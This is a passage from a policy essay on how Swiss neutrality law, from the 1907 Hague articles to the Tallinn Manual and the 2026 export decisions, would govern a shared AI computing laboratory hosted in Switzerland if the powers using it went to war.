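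*The Law of Neutrality in Cyberspace* (2021) reports that most of the experts behind the Tallinn Manual, an influential but unofficial guide to the law of cyber operations, extended Article 8 to the internet, agreeing that a country at war could use a public, openly accessible network in a neutral country for military purposes. The study notes that the manual does not explain why the network has to be public. At the 1907 conference, a Colonel Borel had said that the article concerned equipment whose operation had "the character of a public service".

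A data centre fits this rule imperfectly. A commercial cloud that anyone can rent is something like a public service, but a laboratory with a handful of approved users is not. An AI cluster can also produce something new, such as a model that selects targets, whereas a cable only carries messages that others have written. A lawyer might compare this to supplying war material, in which case Article 7 would be more relevant. Under that article, a neutral country need not prevent private companies from exporting arms to the warring sides. The neutral government itself may not supply arms, so a cluster owned by a federal university would be in a weaker legal position than one owned by a private foundation or an international organisation.

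Even if Article 8 does not cover data centres, Switzerland would not necessarily have to close them to the warring sides. The Swiss delegation noted in 1907 that Articles 6 to 9 were clarifications and not a complete list, so a use they do not mention is neither clearly allowed nor clearly forbidden. Article 3, however, forbids a country at war to use a communications installation that it built on neutral territory before the war for purely military purposes and never opened to the public. If the United States or China had paid for its own part of the laboratory and then used it to communicate with its forces, Switzerland would have to stop that use.

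*Switzerland's position paper on the application of international law in cyberspace* (Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, 2021) accepts that neutrality applies to computer networks and that Switzerland must keep the warring sides out of networks under its military's control. The paper also notes that a country can close its airspace to particular aircraft but cannot control internet traffic in the same way. This is a reasonable excuse for letting data pass through Switzerland, but a much less convincing one for a laboratory that knows its users and approves each job.

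Users can abuse a neutral host if they can hide what they are doing. During the First World War, the United States, then neutral, let the German embassy send coded messages over an American cable to help peace diplomacy. In 1917 Germany used this privilege to offer Mexico an alliance and American territory. Switzerland was more cautious, allowing international telegrams only in its national languages or English and banning codes for everyone except governments and embassies. A laboratory that wanted to stay open during a war might similarly need to run only tests that its own staff could read and the other side could inspect.

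### Google's cloud and the war with Iran

The dispute in 2026 over Google's work for Israel showed how little Swiss law covers computing services. Google and Amazon have a $1.2 billion contract to supply Israel's government and military with cloud infrastructure, and Google has an important development centre in Zurich. According to SRF's *Regulierungslücke Cloud?*, the Swiss foreign ministry and the State Secretariat for Economic Affairs (SECO) examined whether companies were providing cloud technology from Switzerland for military purposes. The magazine Republik found that neither the law on private security services abroad nor the Goods Control Act, which covers dual-use exports, applied to Google's arrangement. SECO acknowledged that armies use modern digital tools and that controls have not kept up. Google says it does not sell these tools for military purposes.

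This gap would help a joint laboratory in peacetime, since the laboratory would probably need no Swiss licence to let foreigners use its cluster. But if a war began, the laboratory would have no settled rule to rely on. The government might have to decide within days, under pressure from both sides and the Swiss public, whether computing time was a form of military support.

Switzerland's response to the war that the United States and Israel fought with Iran in 2026 suggests how it might decide. The Swiss Federal Council's *Iran conflict* (2026) records that the government issued no new licences for exporting war materiel to the United States after the war escalated on 28 February. It let exporters use their existing licences because it judged that they had no relevance to the war at the time. Experts from three ministries would regularly review those exports as well as dual-use goods. The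 government was then negotiating tariffs with Washington, so this is fairly good evidence that it would apply neutrality law to the United States even when that was inconvenient. It also shows that the government prefers case-by-case review to a complete ban.

A war with China would be a harder test, because the laboratory's American licence might require it to exclude Chinese users. If Article 9 applied, the Swiss government would have to make sure that the operator treated both sides equally. The operator could then obey both governments only by closing the cluster to Americans and Chinese alike.

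According to *The Law of Neutrality in Cyberspace*, a permanently neutral country must avoid peacetime commitments that would make it impossible to stay neutral in a war. A promise to enforce American licence conditions at all times could be such a commitment, so Switzerland would have to consider this before signing. The treaty could instead suspend both powers' access on the same day if they went to war with each other. Lawyers disagree about how serious a conflict must be before neutrality law applies, and a cyberattack might leave the question open for weeks, so the treaty would also have to name someone to decide when the suspension began.

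Neutral status should in principle protect the laboratory's building. Countries at war may not attack neutral territory, and CCDCOE, the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Tallinn, notes that they also may not use cyber operations to exercise the rights of a warring party there. The Tallinn Manual's experts were less certain about attacks elsewhere whose effects spread to a neutral country, and thought each case would depend on its circumstances. The protection would be weaker if one side believed that the laboratory was helping the other's forces and that the Swiss government had failed to stop it. Suspending both sides' access would remove that reason for an attack. The laboratory's staff could still continue their own research on open models, using the chips they already had.
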